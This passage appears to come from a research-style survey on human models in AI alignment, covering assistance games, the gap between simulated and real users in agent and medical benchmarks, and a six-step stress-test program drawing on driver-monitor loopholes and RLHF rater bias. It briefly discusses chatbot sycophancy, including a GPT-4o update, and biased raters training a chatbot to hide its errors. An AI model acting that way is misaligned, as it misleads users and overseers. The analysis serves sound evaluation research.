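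Suppose everyone has a usual route, either A or B, and takes it 90% of the time. If 73% of people usually take B, the model initially gives A a 32% chance. After the person takes A once, the model gives A a 72% chance the next day, and after four days of A, 90%. An ordinary Boltzmann model that started at 32% would stay at 32%.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality was no better than random guessing at predicting the players' next actions. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate people in those kitchens, even though it learned about each player only during a game of less than three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained some cooking agents with the new model and others with Boltzmann rationality, then paired them with a simulated person. The agents trained with the new model consistently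 did better.

Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test these agents with real partners. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did no better than agents that couldn't, which is surprising if adapting to habits is the main benefit. The model also assumes that people are not too far from optimal and that the designer already knows the reward function. If the designer doesn't know it, four days on route A could mean either a habit or a preference for A. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this to future work.

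### AssistanceZero and building houses

Early assistance games had few possible goals, often ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint, and the assistant tries to help without seeing it. The assistant's neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. A search program uses both predictions to compare possible actions.

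The researchers tried eight human models. Two pursued the reward directly, and one of those approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated five people who had been recorded building a total of 18 houses. The other three combined imitation with a search for rewarding actions. The table compares four models with real people. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

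| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, close to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than people do. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. Adding search to the imitation model made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building speed close to people's.

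Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. The reward-seeking models produced the worst assistants, and the models that combined imitation with search produced the best. As in the study of teaching, the human model that made the best predictions was not the most useful.

Sixteen people then tried the assistant trained with the last model in the table. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than on their own. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections.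 For example, when a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can help real people using a human model fitted to a small amount of data. But the blueprint gave every participant a clear, fixed goal, which many people who ask for help don't have. Helping is even harder when a person's goals change in response to the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose the person's preferences in response to earlier rounds. Real preferences rarely change in such an adversarial way, but an assistant can still change what its user wants.

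Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way, using a language model to simulate the user. Such a chatbot would have an incentive to ask questions when a request is unclear, but it would learn from the simulated user's answers which questions help.

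## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

Developers commonly train and test assistants with a user simulator, a program that uses a language model to play the user. They need one because a fixed list of questions can't test a conversation, in which each user message depends on what the assistant has just written.

A user simulator is itself a model of human behavior, so it can be wrong. Testing an assistant with an unrealistic simulator gives a misleading score, and an assistant trained with one may learn habits that work better with the simulator than with people.

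### How a user simulator works

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents for airlines and shops, has a typical design. An instruction tells a language model who the customer is and what they want, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Dialogue rules tell it to reveal details gradually, to invent nothing, and to end the conversation once it has achieved the goal. The agent can look up and change records in a database while it talks to this customer. Afterwards, a program scores the agent by checking whether the database matches the expected result.

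Each part of τ-bench's design makes assumptions about people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that a τ-bench customer can't decide against the goal, whereas real customers often lose interest. The scoring assumes that customers care only about the final state of the database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customers and judged 71% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successes. They also judged that a third of the conversations it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Both kinds of judgment can be wrong, since exact matching can reject a valid alternative solution and a customer can miss a mistake.

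Safety tests build simulated users from similar parts. The simulator in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a persona, a hidden adversarial goal and instructions for probing the assistant. Each conversation lasts at most six turns.

### The Bean study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on the same medical task. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each completed up to two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant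 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home (the control group). Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient and consulted one of the models.

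| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

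Information got lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out details the model needed. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models still suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

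The simulated patients predicted little of how people performed. They named a relevant condition nearly twice as often as people did and found different scenarios hard. Their results for choosing care were weakly related to people's. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

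The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The study also dates from August to October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

Not all tests of newer systems show how they perform with real users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies, but that test used written cases rather than real users. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic, which is much closer to ordinary use.

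### Simulated customers in agent tests

In the largest comparison on τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages as a customer differed from people's.

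| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| changed approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers complained when things went wrong, while simulated ones tended to politely suggest trying something else. Simulated users also gave too much information at once. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's first messages in ordinary chatbot conversations covered 56% of what they wanted, compared with 70% to 77% for two recent models playing users, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent tested with such users gets little practice at working out what a vague request means.

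Simulated users can make an agent look either better or worse than it is with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with US participants. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with US participants.

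Luck may explain part of the first difference. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as those with no successes in five simulated runs, and some of these would probably have had a success or two in another five. Luck is less likely to explain the difference on the moderate tasks, although there were only three of them.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from the customer, for instance through a misunderstanding. These arguably still count against the agent, because a deployed agent has to serve customers who misunderstand things.

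### Customers who lose interest

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing a role, so they had no more reason than a simulator to leave the conversation. Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a simulator received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

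The simulator imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly, but not people who didn't buy. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, the simulated customer might ask about the price where the real one wrote that they were busy.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient barely helped. Its customers became less interested overall, but not the right ones, and those who represented eventual buyers were now too reluctant. The mistake also affects which sales tactics look good. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so training a sales agent in simulation would probably make it too pushy.

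### Newer simulators that argue too much

It is no longer safe to assume that every simulator agrees too much. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and compared the user's reply with simulated ones.

| | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
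|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected far more often than real users did, but being challenged raised its rate of objecting by about as much as it raised theirs. GPT-6 Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's false belief, GPT-6 Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users, and it often corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Language models did the labeling, and two of them agreed only moderately on which positions were correct, so the exact figures are uncertain.

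In tests of sycophancy, a simulated user pressures an assistant to change its answer. If the simulated user applies pressure mostly when the assistant is wrong, the test shows little about whether the assistant would keep a correct answer.

### Too little variety between people

Simulators are better at predicting what people prefer on average than what a particular person prefers. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, playing each participant based on that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the real participants did. But they picked their real counterpart's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The real participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

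The simulated rankings also depended heavily on the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. It ranked the chatbot it read first as the best in 45% of trials, and the chatbot it read last as the best in 7%. The simulated people resembled each other much more than the real ones did, especially when the topic was emotional wellbeing. They tended toward subjects such as remote work and avoided divisive ones that real participants had raised, such as abortion.

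### Why simulators lean this way

Most simulated users are assistant models instructed to act as a user, and their training as assistants still affects their behavior. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a conversation in which a user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it didn't know. When GPT-4o wrote the user's next message, it offered an answer to the question the user had asked 61% of the time.

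Simulators also have knowledge that users lack. The Bean study instructed its simulated patients to act as if they had no medical knowledge, but the model playing them had plenty and could see the whole scenario. *ChatBench* (2025) found that a simulator without extra training could not reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do with an AI's help. But too much knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. When Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, it corrected its own side less often but still disputed nearly as many of the challenges it judged wrong.

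A simulator that always gives the most typical response hides differences between people. Suppose 60% of patients would mention that their headache came on suddenly, and a chatbot gives the right advice only to them. A simulator that does what most patients do will always mention the sudden onset, so the chatbot will appear perfect even though it fails 40% of patients.

### Models trained to act as users

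One remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b this way on about 344,000 ChatGPT conversations. It answered its own question only 6% of the time in the test above, and it was much better than GPT-4o at recognizing when a conversation should end. As the assistant in math and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

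The researchers considered the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. A simulator can also lower an assistant's score by being a confusing user. In the τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues rated its overall resemblance to people at 62 out of 100, below GPT-4o's 71 and the score of about 93 that one group of people got when compared with another.

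Gul and colleagues tried to make a simulated user that behaves naturally and sticks to its task. They trained UserLM-2.0 with rewards for conveying everything in the user's goal and for being classified as human by a program that detects simulated users. They retrained this detector every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that got it classified as human, and it became less natural by other measures.

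A simulated conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic errors and at least one of three detectors classified it as human. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% of the best earlier simulator's, 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 80.2% of real conversations. But the detector requirement was lenient. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them, on average, a 9% chance of being real. On the most complicated goals, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid. The study also didn't test whether assistants succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people.

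### The case for simulators

Developers may use simulators more for speed and volume than to save money. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in all, which many developers could afford, but collecting the data took nearly eight weeks. A developer may want to test a new version every day or train on many thousands of conversations. Gul and colleagues estimate that UserLM-2.0 produces 100 valid conversations for 11 cents.

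A simulated user can also repeat a conversation exactly up to some point and then get a different reply, while a person would remember the first attempt. Simulated users can replace volunteers in tests that would be too dangerous for people, such as checking whether a chatbot recognizes a medical emergency while the user is having one.

The case for simulated users is strongest when the aim is to find faults. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a simulated customer, a developer can read the transcript and confirm the mistake, even if the simulated customer was not typical. But to estimate how often the mistake will happen to real customers, the developer needs a simulator that behaves like them.

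### What calibration would have to show

Simulated users that sound human can still be poor stand-ins for people. In a small study in *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators who read 64 transcripts could not tell simulated users from real ones. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that the simulators that seem most human are not necessarily the ones with which an agent succeeds and fails as it does with people. Calibration therefore has to compare the same agent's outcomes with simulated and real users on the same tasks. Its success rates with the two groups should match on both easy and hard tasks, and its failures should have similar causes.

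The simulator should also respond as people do when the assistant changes. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time with version A of an assistant and 60% with version B, while simulated users succeed 50% of the time with both. The simulator gets the average right but can't show that B is better.

Simulated users that match one group of people well may not match another as well. Among the American participants studied by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. How much detail simulated users must match depends on their purpose. GPT-4o's imitations of the PRISM-X participants were good enough to rank four chatbots overall, but a developer of personalized chatbots would need them to predict individual choices.

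The comparison should use people whose conversations did not help build the simulator, and they need something real at stake if the question is whether users will give up or pay. A developer who switches simulators would have to repeat the comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol came noticeably closer to people than GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, in how its objections depended on whether the assistant had challenged it, but it objected even more often overall.

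## How to stress-test a method that depends on a human model

Comparing simulated users with real ones shows how accurate a human model is, but not whether it is safe to rely on. The same error can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. A designer also needs to know how far people can depart from the model before the harm passes an acceptable limit, and whether real people ever depart that far. A test program for this has six steps:

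1. Write down every assumption about people.
2. Vary each assumption and record the harm that results.
3. Search for the plausible behavior that does the most damage.
4. Test with real people, including novices.
5. Observe them for long enough to see them adapt.
6. After release, watch for behavior that doesn't fit the model, with a rule for when to stop.

The first three steps need no volunteers, so designers can do them cheaply and use the results to decide what to test on people.

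### How many hazards a driver has to catch

In a constructed example, a car with partial automation meets 100 hazards per million miles that it cannot handle. The driver has to catch them, and every miss causes a crash:

$$\text{crashes} = \text{hazards} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})$$

If drivers catch 99% of the hazards, there is 1 crash per million miles, compared with 20 if they catch 80%. A company that sets a limit of 5 crashes per million miles therefore needs drivers to catch at least 95% of the hazards.

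The example shows why the second step records harm as well as predictive accuracy. If the company assumes that drivers have a catch rate of 99% and the real rate is 95%, its prediction of their behavior is off by four percentage points, but there are five times as many crashes as it expected. The same four-point error leads to only 9% more crashes than expected if the company assumes 54% and the real rate is 50%. A program that infers goals can have the same problem, like the one that correctly predicted 99 days of boring work but got the person's goal wrong.

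Writing down the assumptions means breaking "the driver catches the hazard" into parts. The driver has to look at the road in time, recognize the hazard, realize that the car won't deal with it, and act quickly enough. The third part is easy to overlook. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers can see a hazard coming and still expect the automation to respond. It also cites a survey of owners of three manufacturers' cars, in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

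Suppose drivers succeed at each of the four parts 98% of the time, provided they succeeded at the ones before. They will catch only 92% of the hazards, and there will be about 8 crashes per million miles. That rate exceeds the limit, even though each assumption looks safe by itself.

A list of assumptions can't include what nobody thought of. Boeing's list, for example, left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Varying one assumption at a time can also miss combinations, such as the alcohol, speeding and probable phone use in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash.

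### Searching for behavior that defeats the safeguard

The third step is to search for combinations like these. For a driver monitor, a program could try thousands of glance patterns and rank them by how much time the driver spends looking away without an alert. Applied to Ford's rule, it would soon find that a driver who keeps glancing back at the road can look away 96% of the time without an alert.

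The same search can test a proposed fix. Euro NCAP's criteria, as the NTSB summarizes them, call for an alert after 3 seconds of looking away, or after a total of 10 seconds in any 30. A two-second look at the road restarts the count. Suppose a driver looks away three times for 2.9 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, then watches the road for 2 seconds and repeats the pattern. If a short glance restarts the three-second timer, this driver never gets an alert and looks away 78% of the time. The stricter rule is still an improvement, because it forces a two-second look at the road about every 11 seconds.

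After the Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators tested Ford's monitor by doing a small search by hand. They put a test driver in a parked Mach-E and connected a display that showed which zone the monitor assigned to his gaze. He looked at several marked points, with and without a phone in his hands. The table gives the results for a phone held upright.

| Where the driver looked | Zone without a phone | Zone with a phone |
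|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Front windshield |
| Low on the windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments |

The comparison points make this a good test because they show that poor eye tracking doesn't explain the result. The monitor correctly separated the windshield from the area just below it, and the investigators had placed the windshield markers far enough from the edge of the zone to allow for the camera's largest tracking error. But the test used one driver following instructions in a parked car, so it shows only that the loophole exists, not how many drivers hold a phone there.

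Organizations that rate cars run similar tests on a larger scale. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes testers covering the camera or the driver's face, and having the driver look away while holding a foam block in both hands. A system should give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or start slowing the car within 20 seconds. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

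A test driver who keeps looking away won't reveal whether brief glances at the road can prevent a monitor's alerts. Such glances kept Ford's monitor from issuing alerts just before the San Antonio crash. Less than three weeks later, IIHS published ratings in which both Ford systems it evaluated met its requirements for attention reminders.

Manufacturers can also design for a known test. According to an explanation quoted in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, Euro NCAP is changing its driver-assistance tests because manufacturers have all learned how to earn the top rating. From 2026, its testers can vary the scenarios to see how sensitive a system is to small changes. Driver-monitoring tests would also benefit from varying the length of the test glance, because a manufacturer that knows the exact length could tune its timer to it.

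### Testing with real people for long enough

A search identifies which behavior would be dangerous, but finding out whether people behave that way requires observing them. In the example, the company could stage a surprise hazard on a test track and count how many drivers catch it. If 59 drivers each face one hazard and all of them catch it, the company can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 95%. It might need a larger trial, because even if the true rate is 99%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 drivers will miss the hazard.

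Each driver can provide only one useful result, since someone who has just faced a staged hazard will expect another. Drivers on a test track also know that someone is watching, so the trial probably overestimates their attention on an ordinary commute.

A trial should include novice drivers, because a company's own test drivers know what the car can't do. The NTSB is particularly concerned about people who are new to a car, such as those who rent one. But unfamiliarity was not a factor in the two BlueCruise crashes or in the board's earlier investigations of partial automation. Experience can also make drivers less attentive, so a trial also needs experienced users, or has to last long enough for novices to become experienced.

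A long trial on ordinary roads can reveal changing habits, such as nudging the wheel to dismiss a reminder, but a trial the size of the month-long Autopilot study can't measure how often drivers catch hazards that the car can't handle. The 14 people in that study drove 12,161 miles with the system on, and at the rate in the example, they would have met about one such hazard. A company could measure both by staging the hazard for one group of drivers on their first day and for another after a month of use.

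The company would have to repeat this work whenever it improved the car. Suppose a new version meets only 10 hazards it can't handle per million miles, down from 100, but drivers relax and catch only 50% of them. There will be 5 crashes per million miles, compared with 1 for the old car, whose drivers caught 99%. To match the old crash rate, drivers would need to catch 90%.

The 50% is invented, and the studies the NTSB cites don't give a real figure. They measure how long drivers look away and how often they do other things, which shows that attention falls but not how many hazards drivers miss as a result. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence on driver assistance.

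### Watching after release, with a rule for stopping

Suppose the company releases the original car and will suspend the feature if it records five crashes within a million miles. If drivers catch 99% of hazards, the chance of suspending it needlessly in any million miles is only 0.4%. If they catch 80%, the company will almost certainly suspend it, but only after five crashes, which will take about 250,000 miles on average. A rule based on earlier signs, such as drivers braking at the last moment, could stop the feature sooner, provided the company has checked that those signs precede crashes.

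Setting the rule before release matters because early evidence is usually ambiguous, and a company that has just launched a product has reasons to interpret that evidence favorably.

The rule also depends on the company learning about crashes. If the company hears of only one in four, the car whose drivers catch 80% will appear to have 5 crashes per million miles instead of 20. The chance that the rule triggers within a given million miles then falls from almost 100% to 56%.

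Underreporting like this is a real possibility. According to the NTSB, the data that Ford's cars sent back to the company did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying, and NHTSA's database of crashes involving partial automation is probably incomplete. US rules now require a car's crash recorder to store 20 seconds of data instead of 5, but the data doesn't have to show whether the automation was on. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding this information. Since July 2022, the European Union has effectively required it for new models, whose recorders must store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

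### Applying the program to learning from comparisons

The same six steps can test an alignment method, such as training an AI system on people's choices between two examples of its behavior. As in RLHF, the assumptions to write down are that raters make only random errors, notice everything that matters, share one set of values and don't change over time.

For the second step, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark that varies some of these assumptions. A simulated teacher watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The robot has to walk on two or four legs, press a button, or sweep an object into a target. The teacher chooses using a predefined reward function for each task, which the learning program never receives. The researchers start with a perfect teacher and change one thing at a time.

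| Teacher | How it departs from perfect choice |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skipping | Declines to choose if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The general formula for the teacher's choice between clips A and B is

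$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^B_t\right)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $r^A_t$ and $r^B_t$ are the rewards at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 for the short-sighted teacher and 1 for the others. Suppose clip A contains a reward of 10 that comes ten steps before the end, and clip B contains a reward of 5 in the last step. The short-sighted teacher values A at 10 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 3.5 and prefers B, although A is twice as good.

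Lee and colleagues score a method by dividing the true reward the trained robot earns by what it earns when trained directly on the true reward function. This score measures harm in the sense used in the second step, because it reflects how much the teacher's mistakes reduce the robot's performance, not just how well the program predicts the teacher's choices.

The two learning methods tested did fairly well with teachers who gave correct answers, including those who skipped comparisons or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties were even more useful than a perfect teacher's answers. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. A standard remedy for unreliable labels, which trains the program to be less certain of each one, did not help.

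One possible reason the random mistakes did so much damage, instead of averaging out, is that the programs assumed the Bradley-Terry formula, under which people rarely get an easy comparison wrong. The mistaken teacher gets 10% of comparisons wrong however easy they are. The formula matches that rate only if the scores of every pair of clips differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This is impossible with three clips, because if A is 2.2 better than B and B is 2.2 better than C, A must be 4.4 better than C. The programs therefore couldn't find scores that fit every pair, and they also had only a limited number of answers to learn from.

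The third step needs errors that consistently favor the wrong clip, and only the short-sighted teacher among the imperfect teachers makes them. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes one way to create such errors. Each of its simulated examples has 20 features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher adds a second set of weights to the true ones. This second set points in a random direction and is scaled to control the strength of the bias. If the added weights are as large as the true ones and unrelated to them, the teacher ranks one pair in four the wrong way around.

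A tester should search for the bias that does the most harm at a given level of accuracy, rather than choose one at random. Suppose two raters each get 5% of comparisons wrong, and 5% of all comparisons involve an answer that hides an error. The first rater's mistakes can fall on any comparison, while the second rater is wrong every time an answer hides an error and never otherwise. The two are equally accurate, but only the second would train a chatbot to hide its errors.

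Even a small consistent bias can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose judgment shifts with their state while working. Suppose 30% of ratings come from tired raters, who are 10 percentage points more likely to pick a confident-sounding answer. In an evenly matched pair, that answer's share rises from 50% to 53%, and its score rises by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's. The paper argues that reward models are likely to learn such a bias, and that more data won't reliably prevent it.

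*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combines the scores of several AI judges to predict people's ratings. The method worked despite some random variation in simulated ratings, but performed worse when the simulated raters consistently scored too high or too low. Asking raters to compare answers would avoid this particular bias, since someone who gives every answer two extra points still ranks them in the same order.

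Horter and colleagues report much better results from varying β according to how likely a question is to trigger a bias. They trained models on questions with three biased answers for every unbiased one. Models that used a fixed or random β gave the right answer about 2% of the time on one set of questions and 10% on the other. With their method, the figures were 68% and 49%. This is impressive, but the training data always included the right answer, in one response out of four. The method would have less evidence of the right answer if every rater shared the bias.

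The remaining steps need people. B-Pref uses none because, as Lee and colleagues explain, testing with real people would be too slow and researchers can't access a real person's reward function to score the result. A developer can partly get around the scoring problem by giving raters an assigned goal or by mixing in questions with known answers. The raters should include people who know little about the subject if such people will rate answers in practice.

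Over several months, raters may get tired or come to trust the chatbot, and the chatbot may get better at persuading them. To watch for these changes, the developer could keep inserting questions with known answers throughout that period. B-Pref can't test for any of this because its teachers don't change during training.

After release, experts could check a random sample of the answers that the reward model scored highly, and the developer could restore the previous version if errors exceeded a set limit. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. A method that passed every simulated test in B-Pref and its successors would complete the second step and part of the third.

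### What standards and the EU AI Act require

Engineers in other fields already follow parts of this program. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including those from foreseeable misuse. Medical device makers run human-factors validation, in which typical users attempt the tasks where a mistake could hurt someone.

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. *Article 9*, as published by the Commission, covers much of the test program. Providers must assess the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and consider what knowledge and training they can expect users to have. They must test the system before release against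 metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, and keep evaluating risks with data from actual use.

The European Commission's *Recital 65*, which explains this part of the law, says foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A provider can't avoid responsibility just by writing instructions it knows many people will ignore.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it, and bring it to a safe stop. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard if it doesn't change behavior, and the doctors who took a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model's suggestions contained mistakes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 9 expressly requires a provider to measure how many errors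 the overseers catch, although a provider could choose that as one of its thresholds under the latter.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

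### Whether worst-case people are realistic

A search for damaging human behavior can find behavior that no real person would show. For example, the theorem that a tiny error in a human model can ruin an inference relies on a person who departs from the model only at the actions that happen to be in the data. Designing for every imaginable person would also make systems worse for ordinary users, as when a robot freezes because it allows for every path people might take.

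The solution is to restrict the search to behavior that people have shown or could easily fall into, and then estimate how common it is. In the driving example, suppose that drivers are asleep during 2% of hazards and catch none of them, while drivers who are awake catch 99% of the rest. There will be about 3 crashes per million miles, which is within the limit, though sleeping drivers account for two of them. If drivers are asleep during 5% of hazards, there will be about 6 crashes, which is too many. Whether the car is safe enough therefore depends on how often drivers fall asleep, which nobody knows for real cars because the videos of sleeping Tesla drivers don't show how common they are.

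*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a similar compromise in law, matching the strictness of requirements such as human oversight to how severe and uncertain the risks are. By that standard, a car or a medical device would need to allow for rarer human behavior than a film recommender would.

### Whether trials are worth the cost

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford months of observation. Doing the cheaper steps first can rule out some designs before any volunteer is involved. Ford did not need a trial with drivers to discover that a 0.2-second glance would restart its timer. Simulated users can also help find failures, as long as tests with real people then confirm the findings.

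How much testing is worthwhile also depends on how close a system is to its limit. If varying an assumption across its plausible range never causes serious harm, there is little reason to measure it precisely. In the example, a company with only 4 hazards per million miles would stay within its limit of 5 crashes even if drivers caught nothing. Precise measurement is harder to avoid when the result depends on a small difference, such as whether drivers catch 94% of hazards or 96%.

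A system can pass a test without reducing harm, which matters when deciding what to pay for. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* states that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. The NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports, which both rate these systems, have sometimes reached different verdicts on the same car. Their ratings describe the quality of a car's safeguards, and only crash data could show whether better-rated cars have fewer accidents.

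### Judging systems more capable than the judges

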